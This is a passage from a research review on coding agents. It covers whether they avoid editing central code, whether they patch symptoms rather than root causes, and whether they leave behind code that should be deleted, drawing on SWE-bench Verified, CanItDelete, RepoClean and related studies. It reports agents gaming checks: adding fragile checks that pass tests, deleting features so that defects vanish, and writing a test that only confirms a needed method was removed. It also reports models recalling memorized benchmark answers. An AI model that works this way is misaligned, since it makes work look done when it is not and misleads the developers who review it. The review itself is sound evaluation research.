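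The preference could be useful. Humans postpone many small gaps because closing them is tedious, and an agent could close them while mathematicians work on the lemmas that contain the main ideas. Gyevnár and DeDeo worry more that mathematicians who want to hand over more work might eventually start to write shorter, more predictable and less connected definitions, because agents are more likely to work on those.

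### How solid is the result?

The regression finds correlations. Gyevnár and DeDeo did not add or remove "sorry" markers, or move a lemma to another part of the graph, to see whether the agents would behave differently, arguing that this would produce very unnatural projects. Definitions in the middle may therefore differ from the others in ways the regression doesn't account for.

The dependency graph is approximate. Extracting the exact graph from Lean would have required every version of every project to compile, and many didn't, so Gyevnár and DeDeo wrote a program that finds references in the text. Compared with Lean's records for the final versions, 86% of the links the program found were real, but it found only 61% of the real links. About a quarter of the real links never appear by name in the code, because Lean adds them automatically. In the four largest projects, the rank correlation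 between estimated and true distance was 0.50 to 0.92 for leaf distance but only 0.32 to 0.65 for root distance, which makes Codex's large dip in root distance less trustworthy than Claude Code's in leaf distance.

All nine projects are public and older than the models, so the agents may have seen the humans' next steps in training. Gyevnár and DeDeo consider their estimates conservative because any contamination between the human and AI edits should make the two look more alike. They treat "the human" as one person, although most of the projects have several contributors with different roles, and they leave out what happened in merges.

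The study's most important limit for coding agents may be that it used a single prompt. Human contributors knew their own recent work and their colleagues' plans, while an agent got a short request and the files. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), Claude Code repeatedly chose its own next change to a program, guided by an instruction file that listed values to advance, and different values led it to build different things. A prompt to improve the central lemmas might have moved many of the agents' edits into the middle.

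### From proofs to programs

The study doesn't meet the first of the three conditions for core avoidance, because no task called for a change to a central definition. An agent that filled a gap at the edge may have done something useful. The study shows what agents prefer when they can choose freely, not whether they fail to make changes that a task requires.

The word "periphery" is also misleading to readers thinking of a program. In the billing software, the date parser uses almost no other modules, so it would be a leaf on Gyevnár and DeDeo's map. The invoice file uses the parser and has two modules above it, so it would be in the middle. Taken literally, the curves would predict that an agent prefers to edit the parser, which is the core module and the right place for the repair.

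Lean's main library, which the nine projects build on, suggests that this holds beyond the example. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng et al., 2026) maps the library's 308,129 definitions, theorems and other named items. Basic types, such as the real numbers, have 273 direct dependents on average and refer to only about four other items. Theorems average 5.5 direct dependents and refer to about 31 other items. Much of the most heavily used material is therefore close to the foundations, the end of the graph that agents did not avoid.

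Li and colleagues also ranked the items by how often they lie on the shortest path between two others, which is one way to find bridges in a graph. None of the top ten bridges are among the ten items with the most direct dependents, though the two groups overlap further down. The real numbers, for example, rank first as a bridge and have 26,637 direct dependents. Gyevnár and DeDeo's regression doesn't count dependents. Their evidence is about the region that agents avoid, which they describe as densely connected, not about all heavily used code. In ordinary software, their finding might apply best to files that both use many others and have many dependents, as files in Baldwin and colleagues' strict "Core" often do.

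Editing a central proof is also safer than editing a central function. In *does lean use the proof of a lemma when applying it?*, a forum thread started by rzeta0 (2024), Lean expert Kyle Miller explains that when a proof uses a lemma, Lean uses only the lemma's statement, never its proof. Replacing the whole proof of a lemma with a thousand dependents therefore doesn't affect them, as long as the statement stays the same. Lean's *The Module System* describes an optional feature that uses this to avoid rechecking other files when a proof changes. By contrast, a new body for the date parser can change the output of all 40 modules that use it. If agents avoid core code for fear of breaking something, this study would mostly miss it, and that fear is an unlikely reason for them to leave a gap in a central proof unfilled. Changes to signatures, or to the bodies of definitions that aren't theorems,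 are riskier and more like changes to ordinary code.

Agents may not edit so narrowly elsewhere either, since Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found almost no overall difference in how many files agents and humans change in ordinary pull requests.

*SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark, comes closer to giving agents an open choice of where to work in ordinary software. It gave them 100 repositories with a total of 4,068 known bugs and asked them to find and fix as many as possible, without telling them what or where the bugs were. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7% of them. It did better in small repositories, fixing 13.4% of the bugs in those under 100,000 lines of code and 1.2% in those over 500,000.

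Lieret and colleagues then gave agents different kinds of help on 20 of the repositories. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 11.0% of the bugs when given the names of the files that the developers had changed, and 19.2% when also given the exact line numbers. It fixed 75.3% when given the text of the original bug reports. A description of the problem helped far more than its location did. Ordinary code has no equivalent of "sorry" to mark every fault, but a bug report partly serves that purpose. If an agent with an open-ended prompt leaves a faulty core file alone, it most likely never noticed the fault, since even an agent that knows which lines to change usually fails to work out what is wrong with them.

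## Do agents fix faults where they arise or where they show?

People usually report where a bug shows, such as a wrong date on an invoice, and the agent has to work out where it arises. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 12 apparently easy tasks that no agent solved and concluded that agents "patch symptoms rather than root causes". Its examples only partly support this, because some failures had little to do with how much other code relies on the faulty part, and some rejected patches may have been valid.

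### Twelve small tasks that no agent solved

Mehtiyev and Assunção analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agents used 14 language models and eight frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Of the 500 tasks, 29 were solved by every agent, 416 by only some agents, and 55 by none.

Researchers often use the size of the reference patch to estimate how hard a task is. By that measure, 12 of the 55 unsolved tasks should have been easy, because the developers changed at most ten lines in a single file. The benchmark's raters estimated that four would take less than 15 minutes and the other eight between 15 minutes and an hour.

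To find out what made these tasks hard, Mehtiyev and Assunção compared them with 25 similarly small tasks that every agent solved. The number of changed lines was not significantly different. The unsolved tasks had more target tests (2.4 on average compared with 1.2), and their bug reports more often included code that reproduces the bug (67% compared with 24%). So a lack of reproduction code doesn't seem to explain the failures.

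Mehtiyev and Assunção then compared the best-performing agents' patches with the reference patches. The agents found the file that the developers had changed in all 12 tasks and edited it in ten. In one task, the agent wrote the correct fix and then abandoned it. In another, it used the wrong commands for TeX, a system for typesetting formulas. They attribute the failures in the other ten tasks to poor architectural judgment, meaning that the agent changed the program at the wrong level or misjudged how far the fix should reach.

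### A figure that doubles its resolution

Their main example, matplotlib-23476, is a bug in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On a high-resolution screen, such as an M1 Mac's, Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution and keeps the original value in a separate variable. The bug appears when someone saves the figure as a Python object and reloads it. The saving code stores the doubled value, and the display code doubles it again. A figure that starts at 200 dots per inch has 400 after one round of saving and loading, and 800 after two.

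The developers fixed this with three lines in figure.py, which restore the original value before the figure is saved. The agent found figure.py and understood the doubling, but tried to prevent it by editing four files of display code. According to Mehtiyev and Assunção, the agents' patches passed the agents' own tests but failed the benchmark's because those check behaviour at the root cause.

This agent may not have patched a symptom. The display code produces the doubled value and the saving code passes it on, so the agent changed an earlier step than the developers did. But it mistook the doubling for the fault. Matplotlib doubles the resolution on purpose, and the real error is that the saving code stores this temporary value.

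The agent was not especially cautious either, since it edited four files when changing three lines in one would have been enough. One of the four, backend_bases.py, could itself be a core module, since its name suggests that several display systems share it. Counting the dependents of all five files would show whether the agent moved away from the core or towards it, but Mehtiyev and Assunção did not count them.

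### Which patches moved away from shared code?

Mehtiyev and Assunção give each of the ten failures a label, such as "Caller → Callee". A caller is a function that uses another function, the callee. The invoice file calls the date parser, so the invoice workaround patches the caller.

A callee always has at least as many dependents as its caller, because everything that depends on the caller also depends on the callee through it. This makes it possible to guess from some of the labels whether the agent moved away from shared code:

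| What the agent changed | What the developers changed | Away from shared code? |
|---|---|---|
| The caller | The callee | Yes |
| Code that uses a value | Code that produces the value | Yes, if the user calls the producer |
| The symptom | The root cause | Probably |
| Individual operations | The type system | Probably |
| Individual components | The code that coordinates them | Probably the reverse |
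| Local and general code | Local code only | The reverse |
| Display code | Saving code | Unclear |
| Applied the fix proposed in the bug report | Redesigned the code | Unclear |
| Added behaviour | Removed behaviour | Not about location |
| Used the wrong control flow | Used the right control flow | Not about location |

Four of the ten failures fit the pattern of the invoice workaround, two of them fairly clearly. (A type system defines a program's kinds of values and what the program can do with them, so many operations usually rely on it.) Two others seem to show the opposite pattern. Code that coordinates components normally calls them, so at least as much code depends on the components as on the coordinator. The agent that changed both local and general code changed more shared code than the developers thought necessary. Adding behaviour instead of removing it is a different habit,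 which can leave old code in place wherever the agent makes the patch.

Even the four failures that fit may not be core avoidance, which requires the agent to leave the core module unchanged. If a module means a whole file, at most two of the 12 tasks could qualify, because agents edited the developers' file in the other ten. The Matplotlib task appears to be one of the two, since the agent edited four files but not figure.py. Avoidance could also happen within a file, because a caller and its callee can be in the same file. Kim and colleagues' comparison of the functions that agents read and edited would be a better way to look for that.

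The 12 tasks also can't show how often agents patch the wrong place. Mehtiyev and Assunção chose only tasks that every agent failed, and a workaround that passed the tests would have counted as a success and excluded the task. They had only one run per agent and task, and they assumed that the reference patch fixed the root cause, which Murphy-Hill and colleagues found is sometimes false. The agents might also have written different patches if they had been explicitly asked for the root cause.

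### Wrong layers in other benchmarks

Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar failure in *OmniCode*. They needed plausible but incorrect patches to check whether agents could write tests that detect them. A language model sorted 100 of these patches for Python programs into categories. Unnecessary changes were the most common problem, but a significant number of patches were classed as "Wrong-layer fix / misdiagnosed root cause".

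This category is broader than core avoidance. It covers patches that correct a program's output instead of its input, as the swap in the invoice file does. But it also covers patches that change a helper function when the calling code needs to change. A helper often has many callers, so an agent that makes this mistake has edited shared code unnecessarily. The category also includes patches that only add a comment.

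The patches are a poor guide to what current agents do because of how they were produced. Many came from fairly small models, such as Llama 3 8B, run through Agentless, a system that takes a language model through a fixed series of steps. Sonwane and colleagues produced others by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to add subtle bugs to correct patches.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed examples from stronger agents. In this benchmark, an agent makes a series of changes to the same program, each building on its earlier work. One task concerned Apache Dubbo, a framework that lets programs call each other over a network. Dubbo uses components called resolvers to supply the values that a function needs. The accept() method determines whether a resolver will handle a value, and resolveValue() then supplies it.

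The task was to make the last resolver in the chain skip a conversion step for data streams. The developers put the check in resolveValue(), so the resolver still accepted the stream and Dubbo could supply the real stream afterwards. The agent's logic was correct, but it put the check in accept(), which made the resolver reject the stream and caused three regression tests to fail. Both methods belong to the same resolver, so this is not a case of an agent avoiding a core module.

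In a task from Nushell, a command-line program, the agent was, if anything, too willing to change shared code. The task was to report an error when someone used "break" outside a loop. The developers added a check and made an exception for one known false alarm. The agent deleted the function that determines whether code is inside a loop, then suppressed the error in every block of code. The tests still passed because a fallback elsewhere happened to catch the error.

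In another Nushell task, the agent came closer to avoiding core code. The developers changed seven files, adding a reusable function to the file that defines types, replacing duplicate code and removing old workarounds. The agent changed two files, writing a helper for its own use and leaving 35 lines of duplicate logic elsewhere. Both patches passed all the target tests. But the agent also changed a shared public interface for the worse, turning a structured description of the expected type into plain text that other code can't easily inspect.

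Deng and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate poor code quality, so they don't show how common each mistake is. For a broader view, a separate analysis by the same team followed tests that stopped passing during runs of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and another model classified the original cause. About 57% of the recorded failures, including those that carried over into later tasks, came from buggy code in the right target. The rest came from missing components or unnecessary changes. Buggy code can be hard to distinguish from misplaced code, as the Dubbo patch shows, but the result is similar to Kim and colleagues' finding that most failed GPT-5 runs had edited at least half of the relevant functions.

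### When the source is the wrong place

An agent that always made changes as close to the source as possible would also make mistakes. Suppose the billing company wants invoices to show "5 March" instead of 05/03/2026. The agent should make this change in the invoice file, because if the parser returned "5 March", the other modules would lose the date they need for their calculations.

*Architecture-Aware Multi-Design Generation for Repository-Level Feature Addition* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, can draw diagrams of how a program's classes relate. The task was to add an option that controls whether the diagrams include modules from Python's standard library. Agentless put the filter in inspector.py, which reads the program at the start. The correct change was in diadefslib.py, which decides what to draw.

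In this case, the system changed code that runs too early in the process. Filtering the modules at the start removed information that later steps needed. If a programmer's class inherited from a class in the standard library, the diagram lost that relationship. Hiding the modules only at the drawing stage would have kept it.

Liu and colleagues chose the example to show why their own system was needed, and Agentless doesn't choose its own steps as a coding agent does. They also didn't count dependents, so it's unclear whether inspector.py is the more central file. But the case is useful because it involves the same kind of misjudgment as the Dubbo patch, with no sign of reluctance to change upstream code. An agent that misunderstands how the parts of a program work together can put a fix too far upstream or too far downstream.

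### Were the failed patches really wrong?

All the conclusions about the 12 unsolved tasks depend on the benchmark having correctly rejected the agents' patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) casts doubt on this. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by filtering out tasks with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. It later audited 138 of the 500 tasks, which its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the problems they found.

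The reviewers found serious problems with the tests or the description in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One task's tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem with a different function fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others that the developers had fixed at the same time. Another 5.1% had other problems.

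A narrow test can make a good patch look misplaced. If a test of the billing program required the date parser to contain a new function with a particular name, it would reject a correct repair of the parser that didn't include that function. A test that checks only the date the parser returns is fair, and it rejects the invoice workaround because the parser still returns the wrong date.

OpenAI did not list the 138 tasks, and none of the six it names is among the 12, so we don't know whether the 12 had fair tests. Most of them were probably in the audit, since even agents with newer models than o3 failed them. If they were typical of the audited tasks, about seven would have serious problems.

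An unfair rejection may be most likely in the case where the agent applied the fix proposed in the bug report but the developers redesigned the code instead. The proposed fix could have been wrong, but if it worked, rejecting it would be unfair. The larger number of target tests in the 12 tasks is also consistent with the objection, because each additional test could require something that the description leaves out. But the number of tests doesn't explain all the failures, as three of the tasks had only one target test.

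Tests can also be too lenient. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites a project called SWE-ABS, which wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on the 30 leading submissions. These tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted. Some of those patches could be workarounds. So although agents may choose where to make a change better than the 12 tasks suggest, the benchmark may be counting other bad choices as successes.

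A newer benchmark doesn't necessarily solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the original's 731 public tasks. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should come with audit results and a list of the hidden requirements that its tests assume. Such a public list for the 12 tasks would make it much easier to tell misplaced patches from unfair tests.

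### Have newer models solved the tasks?

The best agent in the study used Claude Opus 4.5 and solved 79.2% of SWE-bench Verified. A co-creator of the benchmark said in the Hacker News discussion *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that Anthropic had reached 93.9% by April 2026. That leaves about 30 tasks unsolved, so the newer model must have solved at least about 24 of the 55 tasks that none of the 19 agents had solved. The overall score doesn't show whether those included any of the 12 small tasks.

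Even a list of solved tasks would not show that newer models have better architectural judgment, because they may have memorized the answers. An agent that has memorized the three lines in figure.py doesn't need to work out where the Matplotlib fix belongs. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the name from a later version of the software.

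Models are less likely to have memorized the fixes for recent security flaws. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six such flaws, all serious and complex. The work began in May 2026 at the password-manager company 1Password. Few of either model's repairs were complete. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added fragile checks that passed the tests without removing the root cause.

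These patches resemble the swap in the invoice file, and they came from newer models than any in Mehtiyev and Assunção's study. But Mierczuk and colleagues chose difficult flaws and varied how correct and complete the information in the prompts was, so their results don't show how often the models fail on ordinary bugs. A fragile check can also be inside the core file, so their findings are better evidence that newer models still treat symptoms than that they avoid changing core code.

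## Do agents build around code that should be removed?

Sometimes the right repair is a deletion. Suppose the billing company's date parser looks like this:

```python
def parse_date(text):
    first, second, year = map(int, text.split("/"))
    if first <= 12:
        return date(year, first, second)   # month first
    return date(year, second, first)       # day first
```

The company always writes the day first, so it has no use for the "if" line and the line below it. Deleting those two lines corrects the date for all 40 modules. But an agent could also keep them and add a way around them:

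```python
def parse_date(text, day_first=False):
    first, second, year = map(int, text.split("/"))
    if day_first:
        return date(year, second, first)   # new: day first on request
    if first <= 12:
        return date(year, first, second)   # old: month first
    return date(year, second, first)
```

If the agent then makes the invoice file request day_first, the invoice shows 5 March but the other 39 modules still receive 3 May. Swapping the day and month in the invoice file has the same result, but here the agent edited the core module.

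Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, call this behaviour deletion avoidance, the "systematic tendency to retain code that an intended edit requires removing". The term describes how patches look and does not imply a motive. They found the pattern in several generations of models.

### Measuring missing deletions

Their main measure is deletion recall:

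deletion recall = lines deleted by both the agent and the developers ÷ lines deleted by the developers

If the developers delete eight lines and the agent deletes six of those plus three others, its deletion recall is 6/8, or 75%. The three extra lines don't affect recall, but they lower the agent's deletion precision, which is the share of its deletions that the developers also made. Here precision is 6/9, or 67%. The patch that adds day_first has a deletion recall of zero because it leaves both old lines in place.

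Ebrahimi and colleagues calculated this for five leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified, all from July to November 2025. The five used different models but the same framework, OpenHands, so differences in tools should matter less. In 377 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the developers had removed at least one line of non-test code without putting it back in the same function, class or module. The researchers kept the 254 tasks that either all five agents solved (197) or none did (57).

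On the 197 tasks that every agent solved, average deletion recall ranged from 65.2% for Kimi K2 to 71.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. The passing patches therefore missed, on average, about 28% to 35% of a task's deletions. On the 57 unsolved tasks, average recall ranged from 19.8% to 30.4%.

Recall varied widely around these averages. Median recall on the solved tasks was 100% for every model, so in at least half of them the agent deleted everything the developers had deleted. In the worst quarter of these tasks, recall was at most 20% to 39%, depending on the model.

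Agents can also have low recall because they delete different lines than the developers did, rather than too few. For a single task, recall divided by precision equals the number of lines the agent deleted divided by the number the developers deleted. On the solved tasks, average precision was 66.2% to 74.3%, close to average recall, so the agents may have deleted about as many lines as the developers but not always the same ones. On the unsolved tasks, recall was lower than precision for every model (19.8% versus 35.0% for Kimi K2, for example), which suggests that the agents deleted too few lines. Neither conclusion is certain, because these are averages over tasks that differ greatly in size.

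Memorization could instead raise deletion recall, because an agent that remembers a reference patch will also remember what to delete. Recall may therefore be lower on unfamiliar code.

### From the right file to the right line

An agent can't delete code that it never finds. To see how much of the gap comes from failed localisation, Ebrahimi and colleagues checked how close the agents' patches came to each line that the developers had deleted in the 197 solved tasks:

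| What the agent's patch did | Share of the developers' deletions |
|---|---|
| Edited the file containing the line | 92.5–94.4% |
| Edited the function, class or module containing the line | 68.1–74.4% |
| Deleted the line itself | 44.6–51.6% |

The last row is lower than average recall because it gives every deleted line the same weight, while average recall gives every task the same weight. In the last row, a task with 100 deleted lines counts as much as 100 tasks with one deleted line each.

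The agents nearly always edited the right file. They less often found the right place in it, which explains the drop between the first two rows. The rate drops another 21 to 28 percentage points in the last step because agents sometimes edited the right function, class or module but left the line in place.

Failed localisation may explain some of that last step too. An agent can change one line of a 200-line function without reading the rest, and patches alone don't show what it read. The agent may also have found a different repair that didn't require the deletion. Logs like those Kim and colleagues analysed could help distinguish these explanations.

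The table also shows that most of the deletions the agents missed were in files they did edit. Only 5.6% to 7.5% of the developers' deletions were in files that the agent did not edit, which is between 10% and 16% of the deletions the agents missed. Avoiding core files could explain at most that share, even if every one of those files were core.

### Guard-and-Go

Ebrahimi and colleagues call a patch "Guard-and-Go" if it keeps the logic that the developers removed and adds a condition or bypass around it, as the patch that adds day_first does. A language model sorted 2,358 patches from the five submissions into three groups. It had to quote lines from the patches as evidence, and the researchers rejected labels whose quotes did not appear in the patches.

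| What the agent did with the logic that the developers removed | Share of patches | Share that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Removed or replaced most of it | 50.8% | 85.2% |
| Kept it and added a way around it (Guard-and-Go) | 29.0% | 72.2% |
| Neither, and addressed the issue elsewhere | 20.2% | 39.6% |

Guard-and-Go also accounts for 29.0% of the patches that passed the tests (494 of 1,703). About 11% of passing patches addressed the issue elsewhere. These are more relevant to core avoidance, but the files they changed could be either more or less central.

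The researchers then divided Guard-and-Go into ten forms, and a model sorted 550 of the 684 patches into these forms. In the most common form, with 221 patches, a new condition handles the reported case and the old logic still runs for all other inputs, as in day_first. Another 95 patches added a branch for one type of input and left the general mechanism alone. A further 71 either suppressed the symptom where it appeared or corrected a wrong result after the program had calculated it, as the swap in the invoice file does. The old code became unreachable in only ten patches. One of the researchers checked 50 of these labels and agreed that the quoted lines fit the definitions, but did not assess whether the patches were good.

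Keeping old code often makes a patch longer. Of the passing Guard-and-Go patches, 61.1% were larger than the developers' patch for the same task, with rates ranging from 33.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 97.8% for GLM-4.6. Later readers also have to work out whether the program still needs both the old code path and the new one.

Keeping the old code is sometimes the right choice. If other companies have downloaded the date parser and rely on month-first dates, an optional day_first setting is a responsible way to add the new behaviour. SWE-bench Verified includes widely used libraries such as Matplotlib, so breaking other people's code is a realistic concern. The projects' own developers decided that the old code could be removed, but they may have known things about its users that an agent can't learn from the repository.

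### Tests that fail if the old code remains

Ordinary tests rarely check whether a patch has removed anything. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore wrote deletion-sensitive tests, which fail if a particular piece of old code is still in the program. They began with the 69 tasks in SWE-bench Verified where deletions make up at least a quarter of the lines the developers changed. In 63 of these, they identified a meaningful deleted piece, such as a condition or a complete block. They set aside 24 tasks whose existing tests already covered the deletion. For 34 of the remaining 39, they wrote a test that failed on the original program and passed on the developers' version.

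The submissions from 2025 might not represent newer systems, so the researchers ran four more recent models on the 34 tasks: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Of the 136 attempts, 86 passed the original tests, and 57 of those also passed the new one. The other 29, about a third of the patches that would normally count as successes, still contained the code the developers had removed. Each model produced six to eight of these patches.

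The rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower than a third. These tasks involve an unusual amount of deletion, and the researchers chose them partly because the existing tests didn't cover the deletions.

The new tests also compare text without running the program. For the date parser, such a test might check that the line "if first <= 12:" no longer appears in parse_date. It would reject a patch that kept the line for a good reason, such as compatibility with other companies' programs. It could also accept a patch that renamed "first" to "a" and kept the fault. Running the parser on 05/03/2026 would be a fairer test of this repair. But a test that runs the program can't detect old code that no input reaches, so a complete check for leftover code needs both kinds of test.

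Ebrahimi and colleagues accept that a patch can keep the old code and still meet the original requirements. The 29 patches fail to remove code that the developers removed, but judging whether they are also bad repairs would require a reviewer who knows the projects.

### CanItDelete

When an agent leaves old code in a bug fix, it may have failed to find the code, focused on writing a replacement, or not realised that anyone wanted the code gone. CanItDelete, a benchmark by the same team, tries to rule out these explanations. It has 200 tasks from real commits in which developers deleted lines from a file and added none. The model receives the whole file and a short request to remove something. A program checks that all the required code is gone and that the rest of the file still behaves the same. Commenting code out doesn't count as deleting it.

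The tasks are deliberately hard. The median file has 1,551 lines, and the model has to delete 34 of them, spread across four places. The median request is only eight words long.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result of the 12 models, with 79.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 74.0%. Qwen3-30B had the worst, with 18.0%. Across all models, 69.8% of failures left in place some of the code that should have been removed. But GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 more often failed by removing all of that code and then deleting or changing something else. GPT-4.1 left code behind in 114 tasks and made unneeded deletions or changes in 14. OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, left code behind in only 20 tasks but made unneeded deletions or changes in 32.

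To find out what the models were missing, Ebrahimi and colleagues gave five of them increasing amounts of help. At the second level, the prompt demanded complete removal and ruled out guards, fallbacks and other workarounds. The third level also named the functions or regions involved, and the fourth marked the exact lines to delete. The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed correctly:

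| Model | Request only | Workarounds forbidden | Regions named | Exact lines marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 79.8% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.0% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 80.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.0% | 67.0% | 68.5% | 85.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.5% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.0% | 27.5% | 27.0% | 56.5% |

(The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 cover 173 tasks, because technical failures affected the others.)

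Only marking the exact lines to remove helped every model, and some failures remained even then. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed 39 of the 200 tasks. In six of them it left code it should have removed, and in the other 33 it removed that code but also made other changes. Qwen3-235B left code it should have removed in 35 tasks, even though the prompt had marked every line of it.

Banning workarounds made almost no difference, though one would expect it to help if the models were simply reluctant to delete. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that models mostly don't know where a deletion should end. They consider this a lack of control rather than ability, which fits their finding that a small model left less code behind after training on examples of deletion.

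However, the basic request already told the model to remove something, so forbidding workarounds added little. CanItDelete also selected tasks with deletions in at least three separate places, so finding the boundaries was likely to be the main difficulty. It provides little evidence about what agents do with a bug report that never mentions deletion, as in SWE-bench Verified.

### When the request doesn't mention removal

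In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took code that developers had deleted from 34 Python projects and put it back into newer versions, where it caused at least one test file to fail. The agent had to find the obsolete code and remove it. The average task involved 257 lines in about 16 files. The best of seven models, GPT-6 Astra, deleted 76.2% of the lines on average but fully solved only 23% of the 200 tasks.

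On a subset of 40 tasks, Yuan and colleagues replaced the cleanup instruction with a general request to repair the program. The share of obsolete lines deleted fell from 69.5% to 37.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol, from 69.7% to 32.7% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and from 50.0% to 21.8% for Qwen3.8-27B. The models' scores for getting failing tests to pass changed by only about 2 to 6 points, so the agents repaired roughly as much of the program as before.

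This is good evidence that agents often don't clean up unless asked. It also avoids one weakness of the SWE-bench analysis, because we know that removing the obsolete code is a valid repair here. Doing so restores the version the developers actually had. Other repairs may also be valid, though. Some of the old lines may have been harmless, and someone who asks for a repair might be annoyed to find 250 deleted lines in the patch.

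An agent may build around old code even when explicitly asked to clean it up. In a task from Jedi, a library for analysing Python code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept an obsolete method for saving an object's state and added another to restore it, while the developers' version had neither method.

In pull requests from everyday work, agents also delete fewer lines than people do. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* reports a medium-sized difference for deleted lines (Cliff's delta of 0.45) and a smaller one for added lines (0.28). The tasks given to agents and people may also have differed.

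### Deleting too much

Other evidence suggests that agents are not generally unwilling to delete code. In *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight combinations of agent and model on 387 real changes in which developers had removed logging code, which records what a program does while it runs. The agents knew that they had to remove some of it, but not which parts or how much. Depending on the combination, in 39% to 54% of tasks they left in some logging code that the developers had removed, and in 50% to 65% they removed some that the developers had kept. Many tasks must have involved both errors.

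Agents may also delete code because it is the quickest way to get rid of a problem. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted defects in 25 pull requests that each added a small feature, then asked agents to review the changes and fix any problems. Without outside feedback, Claude Fable 5.1 cleared the defects in 44 of 125 runs by removing part of the new feature, usually a whole file. Two smaller models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, did so in 31 and 13 runs. Wynter's company sells a tool meant to prevent this, but a separate scoring program produced the counts.

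These deletions were fairly safe for the rest of the program, because no existing code could have relied on a file that the pull request had just added. Removing established code is riskier. In RepoClean, 113 tasks had some test files that passed at the start, and the seven models caused at least one of those files to fail in 115 of 791 runs on those tasks. In one case, Kimi K2's successor, Kimi K3, deleted a method that the program still needed, then wrote a test that checked only that the method was gone.

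### How central was the code that agents kept?

Ebrahimi and colleagues did not report how many files depended on the code that agents left in place. RepoClean analyzes the number of lines and files in each cleanup, which doesn't show how many other files depend on that code. Any link between agents avoiding deletion and the code being in core modules is therefore an inference.

Agents may build around heavily used code because removing it takes more work. Before deleting a function with 40 callers, an agent has to check all 40 and perhaps change some of them, whereas it can add an optional setting without changing any. On the other hand, developers may write more tests for heavily used code, so more of the patches that leave a fault in it would fail. The lines that agents kept could also be mostly in peripheral files, where only the agent's own judgement kept it from deleting them.

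The submissions and reference patches for SWE-bench Verified are public, so researchers could compare deletion recall in core and peripheral files for deletions of similar size. Lower recall in core files would suggest that dependents make agents less likely to delete code. Equal recall would suggest that agents avoid deleting code in general, regardless of whether it is core.

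## What evidence runs against a general reluctance to change the core?

Several studies have found that agents often edit central files when the request names them, and often change code that needs no change. An agent with a general reluctance to change core code would seldom do either, so these findings make it hard to believe that agents are simply timid. They don't rule out core avoidance, though, because none of the studies counted how many files depend on the code that agents edited.

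### When the request names the core

Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what the program does. Suppose the billing company wants every module that calls the date parser to state which country a date comes from, to prepare for foreign invoices. The agent has to change the parser and then all 40 modules that use it, because any call that leaves out the country will now fail. In practice, agents seem more likely to change the parser and then miss some of the modules than to leave the parser unchanged, as a timid agent would.

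The main evidence comes from *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 170 refactoring tasks from 70 open-source projects in seven programming languages. Experts rewrote each task description to state which components should change, how, and what behaviour must stay the same. They also removed tests that were too narrow or too broad, the problems OpenAI had found in SWE-bench Verified. The developers' patches changed 11.5 source files on average, whereas 86% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified involve a single file. One task, from NASA's F Prime flight software, switches 244 files from one large shared header file to a new one.

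Six models attempted the tasks in two frameworks. GPT-5.2 had the best result, solving 41.2% of the tasks in OpenHands and 21.8% in a simpler framework, mini-SWE-agent. Shi and colleagues compared the number of files changed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 with the number changed by the developers. The distributions were similar for changes of up to about five files. But 90% of the agents' patches changed about ten files or fewer, while 90% of the developers' patches changed about 20 or fewer. The agents often found and edited the files at the centre of the refactoring but missed callers, configuration files, documentation and the data that tests rely on.

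The study gives no figure for "often", and its "core files" are the files central to the refactoring, which may not have many dependents. These files and those with many dependents probably overlap a lot, since a refactoring that forces many callers to change must involve code with many callers. The limits of 300 steps and $10 per task may also have cut some of the largest attempts short.

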